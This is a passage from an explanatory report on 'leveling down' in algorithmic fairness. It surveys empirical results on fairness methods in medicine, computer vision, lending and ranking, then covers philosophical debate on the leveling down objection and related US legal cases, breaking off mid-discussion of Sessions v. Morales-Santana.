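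## Leveling down in medicine, computer vision, lending and ranking

When AI helps diagnose disease, leveling down can mean missing cancers. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer, so doctors can monitor those at high risk. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, possibly because most of its training data came from white patients.

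Suppose the system flags 90 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, but only 60 of every 100 such Black patients. Engineers change Black patients' ratings from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with the lowest-confidence ratings. This catches more cancers, but some healthy people get unnecessary scans. Suppose recall for Black patients has risen from 60% to 75% by the time the extra errors become unacceptable.

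The engineers can still close the remaining gap by changing the least confident "high risk" ratings among white patients to "low risk". This lowers recall for white patients to 75%, the same as for Black patients. The system then misses 15 more of every 100 cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off. As in the bail example, the two steps together are redistribution, and only the second is leveling down.

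The second step seems to do little harm if the engineers judge it by accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. Accuracy can be a very poor measure for rare diseases. If fewer than 1% of people have a cancer, a system that labels everyone healthy is more than 99% accurate.

Bowel cancer screening involves a similar choice, even without AI. The usual test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold are referred for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. Women with bowel cancer are more likely than men with the disease to fall below any given threshold. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) compares the United Kingdom, which had a single threshold of 120 micrograms per gram, with Sweden, which uses 40 for women and 80 for men. Sweden's thresholds made detection more equal, but more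 colonoscopies found nothing.

A health service that can't afford more colonoscopies could equalize detection by raising the threshold for men but not for women. Abdulrahman and Trengove, who work for the drug company GSK, reject this because it would miss more cancers in men. They prefer a lower threshold for women because a colonoscopy is fairly safe. In one trial, about 12,000 people had the procedure, and none died or had a perforated bowel within 30 days.

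### What two standard toolkits do

Mittelstadt and his co-authors also ran two widely used fairness toolkits on real data. One was Fairlearn, whose introductory example trains a decision tree on the Adult census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They let the tree grow deeper so that it could treat the groups differently, and ran it with three constraints, which equalized selection rates, recall, and the true negative rate (the share of people earning $50,000 or less whom the tree correctly identifies).

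In all three runs, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. Men were the advantaged group for selection rates and recall, and women for the true negative rate.

The second toolkit was IBM's AI Fairness 360. Some of its code samples didn't improve fairness even on their own training data, so Mittelstadt and his co-authors reported one that did, which uses a method called reweighing. Reweighing gives more weight to training records whose combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. Suppose 30% of the people in a data set are women and 70% of all the people have good credit. We'd then expect 21% of the records to be of women with good credit. If only 19% are, each of those records counts about 1.1 times. In the reported results, women gained and men lost. The data set was German Credit according to the paper's text, but Adult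 according to the chart's caption.

None of these runs is leveling down in the narrow sense, because the disadvantaged group gained every time. They count in the wide sense if the same gain was possible with a smaller loss for the other group, but the runs alone don't show whether it was. They do show a problem with standard fairness reports, which give the difference between two groups' rates but not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell who lost.

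### Face classifiers that got worse for both groups

Zietlow and colleagues found much clearer cases of leveling down in computer vision. They used CelebA, a data set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". They trained image classifiers to predict 13 of these labels, with men and women as the groups, and compared classifiers that used one of seven existing fairness methods with the same kind of classifier that used none.

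The table gives recall in percent, averaged over the 13 labels. The first column of results is for whichever group has higher recall on each label, and the second is for the other group.

| Method | Higher-recall group | Lower-recall group | Gap | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the recall gap | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 | leveling down |
| FairMixup | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 | leveling down |
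| Adding synthetic images | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 | leveling down |
| Predicting group and label together | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 | leveling down, barely |
| Weighting | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 | redistribution |
| Separate outputs for each group | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 | leveling up |
| Hiding gender from the classifier | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 | gap widened |

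The intervention may have changed which group had higher recall. This can't affect the result for the first two methods, because both groups had lower recall afterwards than either group had before.

Recall makes some methods look better than they are, since a classifier can raise its recall just by predicting "yes" more often. Training with separate outputs increased recall for both groups but lowered accuracy for both. Accuracy fell for the worse-served group under all seven methods, by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. Under five of them, the accuracy gap between the groups also widened, which is worse than leveling down because leveling down at least narrows the gap.

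### Why the constraint finds no gap to close

The lender in the earlier example levels down because that is the cheapest way to satisfy the constraint. Zietlow and colleagues have a different explanation for the image classifiers. They divide each group's expected error into three parts:

- Noise (N) is error that no model could avoid, because similar cases have different correct answers.
- Bias (B) is error from a model too simple to capture the pattern. (This is the statistical meaning of the word.)
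- Variance (V) is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. It is also unrelated to the variance in the Meta settlement.

In a slightly simplified form, the gap between groups A and D is

|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_D + B_D + V_D)|.

With a simple model, noise and bias cause most of the errors. These errors show up in the training data, so a method that balances the groups' training errors usually helps balance their errors on new cases too.

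A large image classifier has enough capacity to fit its training photographs almost perfectly, even with randomly assigned labels. Its training error is therefore close to zero for both groups, and a constraint on training error has almost no gap to correct. On new photographs the gap is roughly |V_A − V_D|, which depends on how well the classifier generalizes to each group. Measuring this gap requires held-out data (examples not used in training), which most of the methods don't use.

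Yet several of these methods narrowed the recall gap on new photographs, probably because they damaged the classifier. Suppose recall is 74% for one group and 61% for the other, and we replace a fifth of the classifier's answers with coin flips. Recall drops to about 69% and 59%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to about 10. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some fairness methods have a similar effect by adding noise to training or adding unsuitable synthetic images.

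This kind of leveling down is an engineering failure that saves no one money, and better generalization could help both groups. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by generating more varied synthetic photographs. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 94.6% for the better-served group and from 90.1% to 90.4% for the other. These gains are small, and the recall gap widened from 12.5 to 15.1 points. Ranking methods by the recall gap alone would put this one below several that made both groups worse off.

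### Later tests on medical images and faces

CelebA was the only data set in these experiments, but other researchers have found similar results in medicine. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods on two collections of chest X-rays. The methods that equalized performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group.

A fairness method can also do harm without making a system fairer. *Hybrid Vision Transformer–GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares ways to stop a diagnostic model from relying on a patient's age or sex. The six strategies didn't differ significantly in how much performance varied between subgroups, but they did differ in how well they served the worst-off subgroup. The original model was among the best for that subgroup, and one version of the neutralizer, which alters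 the images to hide age and sex, was the worst.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tried 13 methods on seven image data sets, four of people's faces or bodies, two of skin conditions and one of birds. For each method, they compared both groups' results with those from a carefully tuned classifier that used no fairness method. One method didn't work on one data set, which left 90 comparisons.

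| Change from the tuned classifier | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups gained | 29 |
| The disadvantaged group gained and the other lost | 9 |
| Both groups lost | 39 |
| The advantaged group gained and the other lost | 13 |

The most common outcome was thus that both groups did worse. Some of these 39 cases may not be leveling down, because the gap didn't always narrow. In one clear case of leveling down, a penalty on the gap between men and women lowered accuracy at recognizing wavy hair from 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-served group and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the other.

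Tan and colleagues also chose the version of each method that did the least harm on a validation set, so engineers who choose by the gap alone might see losses more often. Even with this precaution, one method, which retrains only the last layer of a network, benefited both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the seven test sets. Keeping the best of many versions favors those that did well on the validation data by chance.

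The 29 cases in which both groups gained show that losses aren't inevitable. On about 10,000 images of skin lesions, a resampling method called bias mimicking achieved leveling up by improving the detection of malignant lesions for both younger and older patients. AUC, the chance that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, rose from 84.7% to 86.5% for the worse-served age group and from 88.8% to 89.5% for the other.

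Data augmentation, which trains the classifier on randomly altered copies of its images, did best. Tan and colleagues report that both groups gained on all seven data sets, although the average gap between them widened slightly on five. Fairness was not the method's original purpose, and someone who judged it by the gap alone would often reject it.

### Models that work with language

Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. A method for removing bias from CLIP leveled down on the wavy-hair task, lowering accuracy from about 83% to 80% for one gender and from 67% to 66% for the other. But on a data set where the task was to identify gender and the groups were defined by race, the same method slightly helped the worse-served group and slightly hurt the other.

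Some evidence also comes from text-only tasks. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Maheshwari and colleagues on image and language tasks with several sensitive attributes, such as race and gender together. In those tasks, fairness methods hurt the best-served group without helping the worst-served one. These are classification results, so they may not carry over to chatbots, where users can gain or lose in ways that a single correct answer doesn't capture.

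### Credit and other data in tables

Chen and colleagues studied tabular data, the rows and columns that banks and courts typically use. They tested eight fairness methods on five data sets covering credit, income, bank deposits, reoffending and healthcare needs. Combining the data sets with four types of model and different choices of sensitive attribute gave 32 tasks with two groups each, and so 256 combinations of method and task. They ran each combination 20 times and counted only statistically significant changes.

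| Share of people who got the favorable prediction | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Disadvantaged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods redistribute rather than level down. This is usually true, but the counts don't rule out leveling down in particular tasks, because the disadvantaged group didn't gain significantly in 92 combinations and the advantaged group may have lost in some of those.

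The averages also differ a lot by method. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to make its predictions less dependent on the sensitive attribute, lowered the advantaged group's rate from 48.9% to 46.2% and raised the other group's rate only from 34.8% to 35.4%. FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data, lowered the advantaged group's rate by about as much but raised the other group's rate to 39.7%, a gain about eight times as large.

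The contrast with images supports Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. Chen and colleagues' models still made errors on 9% of their training data on average, so there were gaps between groups for the fairness methods to reduce. The methods also changed the groups' rates in the same directions on training data and on new data.

Chen and colleagues then applied one method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, and the advantaged group lost nothing. Compared with applying the method to everyone, accuracy was about the same, and the overall share of favorable predictions rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. The gap between the groups' rates was significantly larger in half of the tasks, because the advantaged group's rate no longer fell.

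A lender may not be able to copy this approach, because it uses group membership explicitly, which US credit law restricts, and because the lender would have to fund any additional loans. The results are also weak evidence about what would happen at an actual lender, because they pool credit with other tasks and the German Credit data set has only 1,000 records.

### Clinical risk scores

When a clinical model predicts what patients will do, it can be hard to tell whether the prediction helps or harms them. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used records from 366,825 US patients on medication for opioid addiction. They trained models to predict who would leave treatment early, so that clinics could offer those patients more support.

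The most accurate model had a much higher false positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. The reported difference and ratio imply that, among patients who didn't leave early, it flagged about 57% of Black patients and 30% of white patients. Setting a separate threshold for each race changed these rates to about 38% and 37%. This redistributed errors, giving Black patients fewer false alarms and white patients more.

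In other cases, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates shrank while both rates rose, which is leveling down if a false positive is a harm. Wang and colleagues report that separate thresholds often worsened both false positive rates and recall for all the groups they compared.

But if a flag brings a patient a reminder call or extra counseling, Black patients already had the advantage, because the model flagged about 79% of the Black patients who left early and only about 56% of the white patients who did. Raising the threshold for Black patients to reduce false alarms then also means offering help to fewer of those who need it. Whether the change is good for them depends on what the clinic does with the flag.

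Results from other clinical studies are mixed. *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, a study of weight-related health risks in India, compares results across castes and levels of household spending. Two methods that adjust a model's predictions improved performance for low-performing groups and reduced it for high-performing ones, and sometimes median performance fell. Two methods that change the training process reduced the differences between groups but substantially lowered median performance.

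In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, a method that considered combinations of race, ethnicity and sex cut the subgroups' rate of missed admissions by 11.3% in one set of hospital records, with no change in the model's overall AUC. This suggests that the method didn't simply make the model worse, although an average improvement doesn't guarantee that every subgroup gained.

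### Why ranking is different

Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another, so a classifier can get worse for everyone at once. In a ranking with a fixed number of places, each place that one group loses goes to the other. Suppose a recruitment site shows ten candidates for every search, eight of them men. A fairness rule that requires five men and five women moves three places from men to women but leaves the total at ten, so it redistributes exposure.

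The same applies if higher places get more attention. If the first place is worth 10 units of attention, the second 9 and so on down to 1, the total is 55 units. Reordering the candidates can change each group's share but not the total. So with only two groups, leveling down in exposure is impossible in either the narrow or the wide sense.

But the people who use the ranking can still lose. Suppose each of the three men who drop out has a 50% chance of suiting the recruiter, and each of the three women who replace them has a 40% chance. The recruiter then finds 0.3 fewer suitable candidates per search on average. If the site underestimated the women and their real chance is 60%, the recruiter gains 0.3 instead. A measured loss of relevance is therefore only as reliable as the site's estimates.

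Leveling down in exposure is possible when places can go unfilled or to something other than candidates. If the recruitment site may show fewer than ten candidates, it can satisfy the rule with two men and two women. The men lose six places, the women gain none, and the site can sell the empty space to advertisers. A site that penalizes itself for showing unsuitable candidates might prefer this to adding three women, for the same reason that the lender preferred to reject people.

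Leveling down can also happen when a third group takes the exposure. An online shop might equalize the exposure of two groups of sellers by giving some of the better-placed group's places to its own products. The better-placed group then loses exposure and the other group gains none, even though all the places are still filled.

Ad delivery resembles the site with optional places, because Meta can fill a housing ad's slot with a different ad.

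Total exposure can change even when the number of places is fixed, because people choose how much to look at. If recruiters find the results less useful, they may read only the first few or stop using the site, and then both men and women get less attention than before. To detect this, the site would have to count how many candidates recruiters view.

Medical screening can also work like a ranking when a health service can scan only a fixed number of people and chooses those with the highest estimated risk. Changing a white patient's rating to "low risk" then frees a scan for someone else. If that scan goes to a Black patient, the second step in the lung cancer example redistributes scans between the groups, though the service may find fewer cancers in total. If nobody uses the scan, the white patient loses it and no one benefits.

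## Whether leveling down is always wrong

If a health service takes a scan away from one patient and nobody else uses it, most people would call that a waste. But someone who values equality for its own sake seems committed to finding something good in it, because the patients are now more equal. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls this problem the leveling down objection. As an argument, it runs like this:

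1. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that removes it makes things better in at least one respect.
2. Some changes remove inequality by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, those changes make things better in at least one respect.
4. But a change that hurts some people and helps no one doesn't make things better in any respect.
5. Therefore, inequality is not bad in itself.

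In the harshest example, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would not help people who are already blind. Almost everyone agrees that this would be wrong. The fourth premise goes further and denies that it would be an improvement in any way. The argument doesn't depend on anyone acting badly, since a natural disaster that destroyed the extra wealth of the rich would raise the same question.

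### Unequal outcomes and unjust treatment

The objection applies only to people who think inequality makes an outcome worse, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians. Deontic egalitarians also think we should often aim for equality, but for a different reason, such as that people have a right to equal shares. They object to how an inequality arose or to someone's failure to correct it.

Suppose we are about to divide some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly among the people waiting. A telic egalitarian has a reason to gather them up and start again, because they think the unequal outcome is bad whatever caused it. Deontic egalitarians who wanted equal shares only to prevent favoritism have no such reason, because nobody chose who got more.

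Gaps between groups in algorithms' results also have different causes. In the hospital example of Liang and colleagues, the test is less accurate for one group, and the hospital already uses the best rule for each. A telic egalitarian can still regret the gap, but on the deontic view that Parfit describes, an inequality that nobody can do anything about is not unjust. If the hospital could have collected better data on the worse-served group but neglected to, those patients have a complaint, but misdiagnosing more of the other group doesn't address it.

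Someone concerned only with favoritism might object when Facebook's ad software predicts from a picture that women won't want a lumber job, but accept a gap that arises because retailers bid more to reach women. The comparison with the wind is weaker for ads, since the platform designed the auction and earns money from it.

Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection entirely by holding that worse-off people have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. But they have less to say about inequalities that nobody caused. Parfit imagines a world whose population is divided into two halves, unaware of each other, with one at a welfare level of 100 and the other at 200. Many people would prefer a world with everyone at 140. A deontic egalitarian can't explain this preference, because no one has treated anyone unjustly.

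### Better in one respect, worse overall

Most telic egalitarians care about things besides equality. These pluralists can hold that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect but terrible overall. Temkin takes this position in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

A pluralist needs to say how much it matters. In the job ad example, 800 people in group A and 500 in group D see the ad. Suppose the value of an outcome is the total number of people who see it, minus w times the gap between the groups:

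value = total − w × gap.

The baseline is worth 1,300 − 300w and the leveled-down outcome of 500/500 is worth 1,000. Leveling down is therefore better overall only if w is greater than 1. If w is 0.5, the baseline is worth 1,150, so a pluralist would reject 500/500. They would accept 600/600, which is worth 1,200, even though A loses 200 viewers and D gains only 100.

Parfit calls people moderates if they think greater inequality never makes things worse overall when it harms no one, but can outweigh a gain in total welfare when the worse-off lose. For example, moderates might prefer half of people at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. Parfit defends this as a substantial position because inequality can grow without hurting anyone only if some people benefit, so the loss of equality and the gain in welfare tend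 to grow together.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that pluralists who measure inequality by adding up individual complaints must give equality very little weight to escape the objection. Suppose one person is 10 units better off than each of 1,000 others, who each have a complaint of size 10. Lowering that person to the others' level removes 10 units of welfare and all 10,000 units of complaint. To avoid favoring this, a pluralist must count each unit of complaint as no more than a thousandth of a unit of welfare, and this limit approaches zero as the population grows. Pluralists can choose a different measure, such as one based on the average complaint, but they then need a reason for the choice besides escaping the objection.

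Health policy offers a more direct solution, which is to ban leveling down. *The ideal of equal health revisited* quotes the economists Culyer and Wagstaff, who define a fair distribution of health care as one that makes people equally healthy, but add that governments may not achieve this by deliberately reducing anyone's health. Such a ban works however much weight equality is given. The paper itself defends a pluralist theory on which leveling down is never good but equality often is.

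Pluralism doesn't justify the standard fairness constraint. A strict parity constraint is equivalent to putting no upper limit on w, since no loss is large enough to excuse a gap. The designer also weighs the gap against the lender's losses or the platform's revenue, whereas a pluralist weighs it against what people in each group lose. In the lender example, 300 applicants lost out on a loan under parity because this was the cheapest way for the lender to comply. A pluralist would have had to consider how much those loans mattered to the applicants.

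### Can something be worse if it is worse for nobody?

Temkin also attacks the reasoning behind the fourth premise. He thinks the objection relies mostly on a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone in some respect. If this is true, equality achieved by leveling down isn't an improvement in any respect, because it isn't better for anyone.

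One of his counterexamples is about future people. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. The later children would have much better lives, but they would be different people, since they would come from different sperm and eggs. If the generation uses up its resources, its children can't complain that they would have been better off under the other policy, because they wouldn't have existed. Using up the resources therefore seems to be the worse choice even though it is worse for nobody.

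In another example, the cruelest murderers have better afterlives than saints. The saints are no worse off than they would be if the murderers got what they deserved. The Slogan therefore implies that nothing about the murderers' good fortune is bad. Temkin finds this much harder to believe than that the Slogan is false.

The philosopher John Broome replied that the murderers' good fortune is an injustice to the saints and therefore bad for them. Temkin answers with a case in which only murderers exist and they live in bliss. Justice still seems worse served, and it isn't plausible that the bliss is bad for the murderers. Broome sees no injustice in this case, because he thinks justice is about how people fare relative to one another.

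Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, defends the principle against Temkin's warning that it would rule out not only equality but many other values, such as freedom, rights and virtue. Ramsay argues that we can explain those other values by what they do for people, but that we can't explain equality of outcome this way. If so, the principle rules out fewer values than Temkin claims, but it still counts against equality of outcome.

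The strongest response is that the leveling down objection may not need the Slogan. Parfit finds the objection more convincing than that general principle, and thinks that appealing to the principle doesn't strengthen it. Someone can believe that it's bad when murderers flourish, even if it's bad for nobody, and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Temkin's examples show at most that some values don't depend on benefits to people, not that equality is one of them. Temkin replies that denying that equality is such a value is not an argument either, and that it does seem unfair for some people to be blind while others can see.

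Parfit thinks the objection has "great force" but isn't decisive. The disagreement matters less than it appears to for anyone deciding whether to use a fairness method. Temkin says he wouldn't blind anyone for the sake of equality. Parfit uses the term strong egalitarianism for the view that equality can outweigh a loss to some people even when no one gains, and only someone who holds that view would choose a leveled-down outcome for its equality alone.

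### An equality that never favors leveling down

Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, reject the first premise. They argue that valuing equality doesn't commit anyone to welcoming every change that removes inequality. Their ideal is the distribution that would result if all the welfare in the available distribution with the highest average were shared equally. They judge how unjust any actual distribution is by its distance from this ideal. They say that a Pareto-inferior outcome is therefore always more unjust than the outcome it is inferior to.

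In the job ad example, suppose the company can choose only between 800/500 and 500/500, and exposure is used as the measure of welfare. The higher average is 650, so the ideal is 650/650. Leveling down to 500/500 makes the groups equal but leaves both 150 short of the ideal, while at 800/500 only D falls short.

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up each group's difference from 650, the baseline of 800/500 and the leveled-down outcome of 500/500 tie at 300, because A's extra 150 counts the same as a shortfall of 150. An outcome of 650/500 would even beat 800/500, although it's worse for A and no better for D. If we count only shortfalls, the baseline scores 150 and 500/500 scores 300, which is the ranking the account needs, but 800/500 and 650/500 still tie. The measure of distance therefore has to include some preference for higher welfare. A critic could say that this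 preference, rather than equality, rules out leveling down.

Estlund (2009), in *Debate*, makes a similar point against Christiano, who argued that it makes no sense to want an equal distribution of something without also wanting more of it. Suppose three friends are choosing a movie and none of them minds which one they see. They would be happy to pick at random, which gives nobody any influence. But if they vote, each can still insist on an equal vote. They care about equal influence without caring how much influence there is. Estlund concludes that wanting equality and wanting more are separate principles.

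Christiano and Braynen can answer that welfare isn't like a vote, because more welfare is always better for the person who has it. This seems right for medical diagnoses and most loans. Their answer also suggests that a fairness measure should compare each group with the best result the system could achieve for everyone, as well as with the other group. But two systems with the same gap could then get different fairness scores just because one of them had better alternatives.

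### Helping the worse-off, or making sure everyone has enough

Other philosophers accept the objection's conclusion and look for a different explanation of why gaps bother us. On the priority view, which Parfit sets out, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", because of their absolute level rather than how they compare with others. People at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a poor person's need for money would be just as urgent if nobody were rich.

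The view can favor redistribution even when some of the good is lost. For instance, we could value each group's exposure at its square root, so that each extra viewer counts for less as the group's exposure rises. The baseline of 800/500 is worth about 50.6. Moving to 650/650 raises the value to 51.0, and any equal outcome above about 641/641 improves on the baseline. Leveling down to 500/500 lowers the value to 44.7. Leveling down can never raise the value, whatever the weights are, because it adds nothing for anyone.

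However, the priority view fits badly with how fairness measures identify the disadvantaged group. By "worse off," Parfit means having a worse life as a whole, and a group that sees an ad less often may be better off in every other way. Men see fewer ads for supermarket cashier jobs than women do, but this alone is no reason to think that showing the ad to one more man is the more urgent benefit. To apply the view properly, a platform would need to know how people's lives are going, which raises privacy problems.

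Temkin objects that the priority view leaves out equality. On that view, there is nothing to regret when the best-off pull further ahead, provided this doesn't use up anything that could have helped the worse-off. In the lending example, if the lender found a way to approve 90% of A instead of 80%, with D still at 50%, that would count as purely an improvement. This won't satisfy someone who suspects that the lender looks harder for good borrowers in A than in D.

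He also argues that the priority view has less of a moral advantage over egalitarianism than its supporters think. They say an outcome is better if a benefit goes to a badly-off person than if an equal benefit goes to a well-off one. So, like egalitarians, they believe that an outcome's value is more than the sum of how good it is for each person. This doesn't expose them to the leveling down objection, but it means they can't dismiss equality merely because it is an impersonal value.

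Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi illustrate it in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. A minimum rate constraint, which requires a system to reach a set level for every group, applies the same idea to algorithms.

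It is hard to decide where to set the threshold and how to judge gaps on either side of it. If 70% recall is enough in cancer screening, a system with 95% recall for one group and 70% for the other passes, although patients in the second group could reasonably ask why it misses a much larger share of their cancers. Under a strict threshold, a system fails if the best achievable recall for one group is 68%, and raising that group's recall from 40% to 68% may not count as progress.

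Hertweck and colleagues argue that it also matters who falls short. In Frankfurt's case, two of the ten people will die whatever happens. If those two always come from the same ethnic group, the distribution seems unjust even though it saves as many people as possible. A lottery would equalize the risk without reducing the number of survivors. They therefore use group fairness measures to test whether a system's failures fall unfairly on one group, whichever ideal of justice the system is meant to meet. They also argue that the right ideal depends on context, and that it would seem unreasonable to impose a kind of fairness that makes every affected group worse off, especially if those groups reject it.

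### Equal error rates as a deontic demand

Critics of equal error rates often point out that the requirement can force a designer to choose an algorithm that is worse for some groups and better for none. The philosopher Sune Holm argues that this is a form of the leveling down objection, with classifications in place of welfare. Holm interprets the demand for equal error rates as deontic egalitarianism, and revises this interpretation in response to a challenge. Holm concludes that defenders of equal error rates have a response to the objection. They can treat equal rates as something a decision-maker owes to the groups, without claiming that an outcome with equal rates is in any way better.

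This response deals with the philosophical problem in the fourth premise, since a hospital that equalizes its errors doesn't have to claim that the additional missed cancers are good in any way. But if the duty to equalize is unconditional, the hospital still has to miss them. Avoiding this practical problem requires the conditional kind of duty that Parfit describes, which gives a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. The usual formulas for equal error rates contain no such condition.

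Holm also relates the argument to proposals for judging algorithms from behind a "veil of ignorance", choosing a system as if you didn't know which group you belonged to. In the job ad example, a person with an equal chance of being in A or D has a 65% chance of seeing the ad at the baseline and a 50% chance after leveling down to 500/500. That person could have a reason to choose a safer outcome such as 640/640, but none to choose 500/500, which is worse if they are in A and no better if they are in D.

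*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* lists other harms of leveling down besides the direct loss: stigma, weaker solidarity between groups, unequal concern for people, and missed opportunities for substantive equality, meaning equality in what people can do and become. If white patients learn that a clinic now misses more of their cancers to match its results for Black patients, they may come to resent the Black patients. The Black patients gained nothing from the change, and they now know that the clinic chose it over improving their care. The clinic could also have used the money and attention that went into the adjustment to collect better data.

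Mittelstadt and his co-authors don't rule out leveling down in principle, but they conclude that designers can rarely justify it in practice. The people who build fairness methods don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis that a justification requires. At a minimum, they would need to know what each group lost, whether the disadvantaged group gained something that the fairness measure doesn't count, and whether leveling up could produce the same gain. Such a gain is most plausible where people compete for jobs.

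### When less exposure for one group helps the other

So far, this report has treated exposure as the measure of benefit, so a group that sees an ad no more often than before counts as gaining nothing. This assumption fails when the people who see an ad compete with one another. Suppose 80 men and 20 women see an ad for one job, all of them apply, and the employer picks one at random. Each woman has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the job. If the platform shows the ad to only 20 of the men, each woman's chance rises to 1 in 40, and the chance that the job goes to a woman rises from 20% to 50%.

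This is leveling down in exposure, because men lose 60 views and women gain none. But the number of jobs hasn't changed, so whatever chance of a job the excluded men lose is redistributed among the remaining applicants of both sexes.

In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on how much of it others have. Education is their main example. A degree is worth less in the job market when more of the other applicants have one, so reducing the advantage of the best-educated can improve everyone else's prospects. This gives people who hold the priority view, and who see no value in equality itself, a reason to support some leveling down. But education also has value that doesn't depend on how much others have, such as the pleasure of reading, and leveling down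 destroys that value without benefiting anyone.

Whether an ad offers a positional good depends largely on how many places there are. The table shows the expected numbers of men and women hired when the employer fills different numbers of identical jobs by lot.

| Jobs | 80 men and 20 women apply | 20 men and 20 women apply | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 men, 0.2 women | 0.5 men, 0.5 women | redistribution |
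| 50 | 40 men, 10 women | 20 men, 20 women | redistribution, with 10 jobs unfilled |
| 100 | 80 men, 20 women | 20 men, 20 women | leveling down |

With 100 jobs, every applicant gets one, and hiding the ad from 60 men leaves 60 jobs empty. A mortgage is more like the last row, since a bank with plenty of money can lend to everyone who qualifies. A single flat is like the first row. The 10% loss of reach that Imana and colleagues measured could therefore do serious harm when the ad is for a mortgage, and much less when it is for a flat that already attracts dozens of applicants.

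In the one-job case, a group's chance of success equals its share of the applicants. This is a partial defense of Meta's variance, which depends only on shares. If everyone who sees an ad for a single flat is equally likely to apply, halving the number of people in each group who see it leaves each group's chance of getting the flat unchanged. It can even make sense for both groups to lose applicants. If the number of men falls from 80 to 15 and the number of women from 20 to 15, the chance that a woman gets the job is again 50%, although five of the original women no longer have any chance.

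This defense has several limits. Most jobs and flats attract applicants from other sources. If 900 people apply without seeing the ad, hiding it from 60 men raises each woman's chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 940. Employers also don't hire at random, and one that chooses from 40 people instead of 100 may miss the best candidate. People can also learn from an ad that a type of work exists or is open to people like them, a benefit that isn't positional and is useful even to someone who doesn't get that particular job.

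The platform could also level up by showing the ad to 60 more women. The chance that the job goes to a woman would also be 50%, the employer would have 160 applicants to choose from, and no man would lose the opportunity to apply. Each of the original 20 women would have a 1 in 160 chance instead of 1 in 100, but 60 other women would have a chance they didn't have before. So even for a purely positional good, leveling down isn't the only way to help women as a group, though it may cost the platform less.

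### What people learn when a benefit disappears

The reason for withdrawing a benefit can matter as much as the loss. Jackson, Mississippi, used to run five public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. After courts ruled that the city could not segregate its recreational facilities, it opened its parks, zoo and other facilities to everyone, but closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the city was treating everyone alike, since neither group could use the pools, and that courts shouldn't strike down an otherwise lawful decision because of the motives behind it.

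This was a clear case of leveling down, because both groups lost pools and Black residents went from one pool to none. Swimming isn't positional either, so Black residents gained nothing from the closure of the white pools. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that by closing the pools because of desegregation, the city was expressing an official view that Black people were unfit to swim with white people. A count of pools per resident would show perfect equality but would not capture this insult, which was a new harm to the group the ruling was supposed to protect.

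The message was different in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). US law made it easier for unmarried American mothers than for unmarried American fathers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. When Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962, a mother needed one year of continuous residence in the United States, while a father needed ten years, five of them after age 14. His father had missed the requirement by 20 days.

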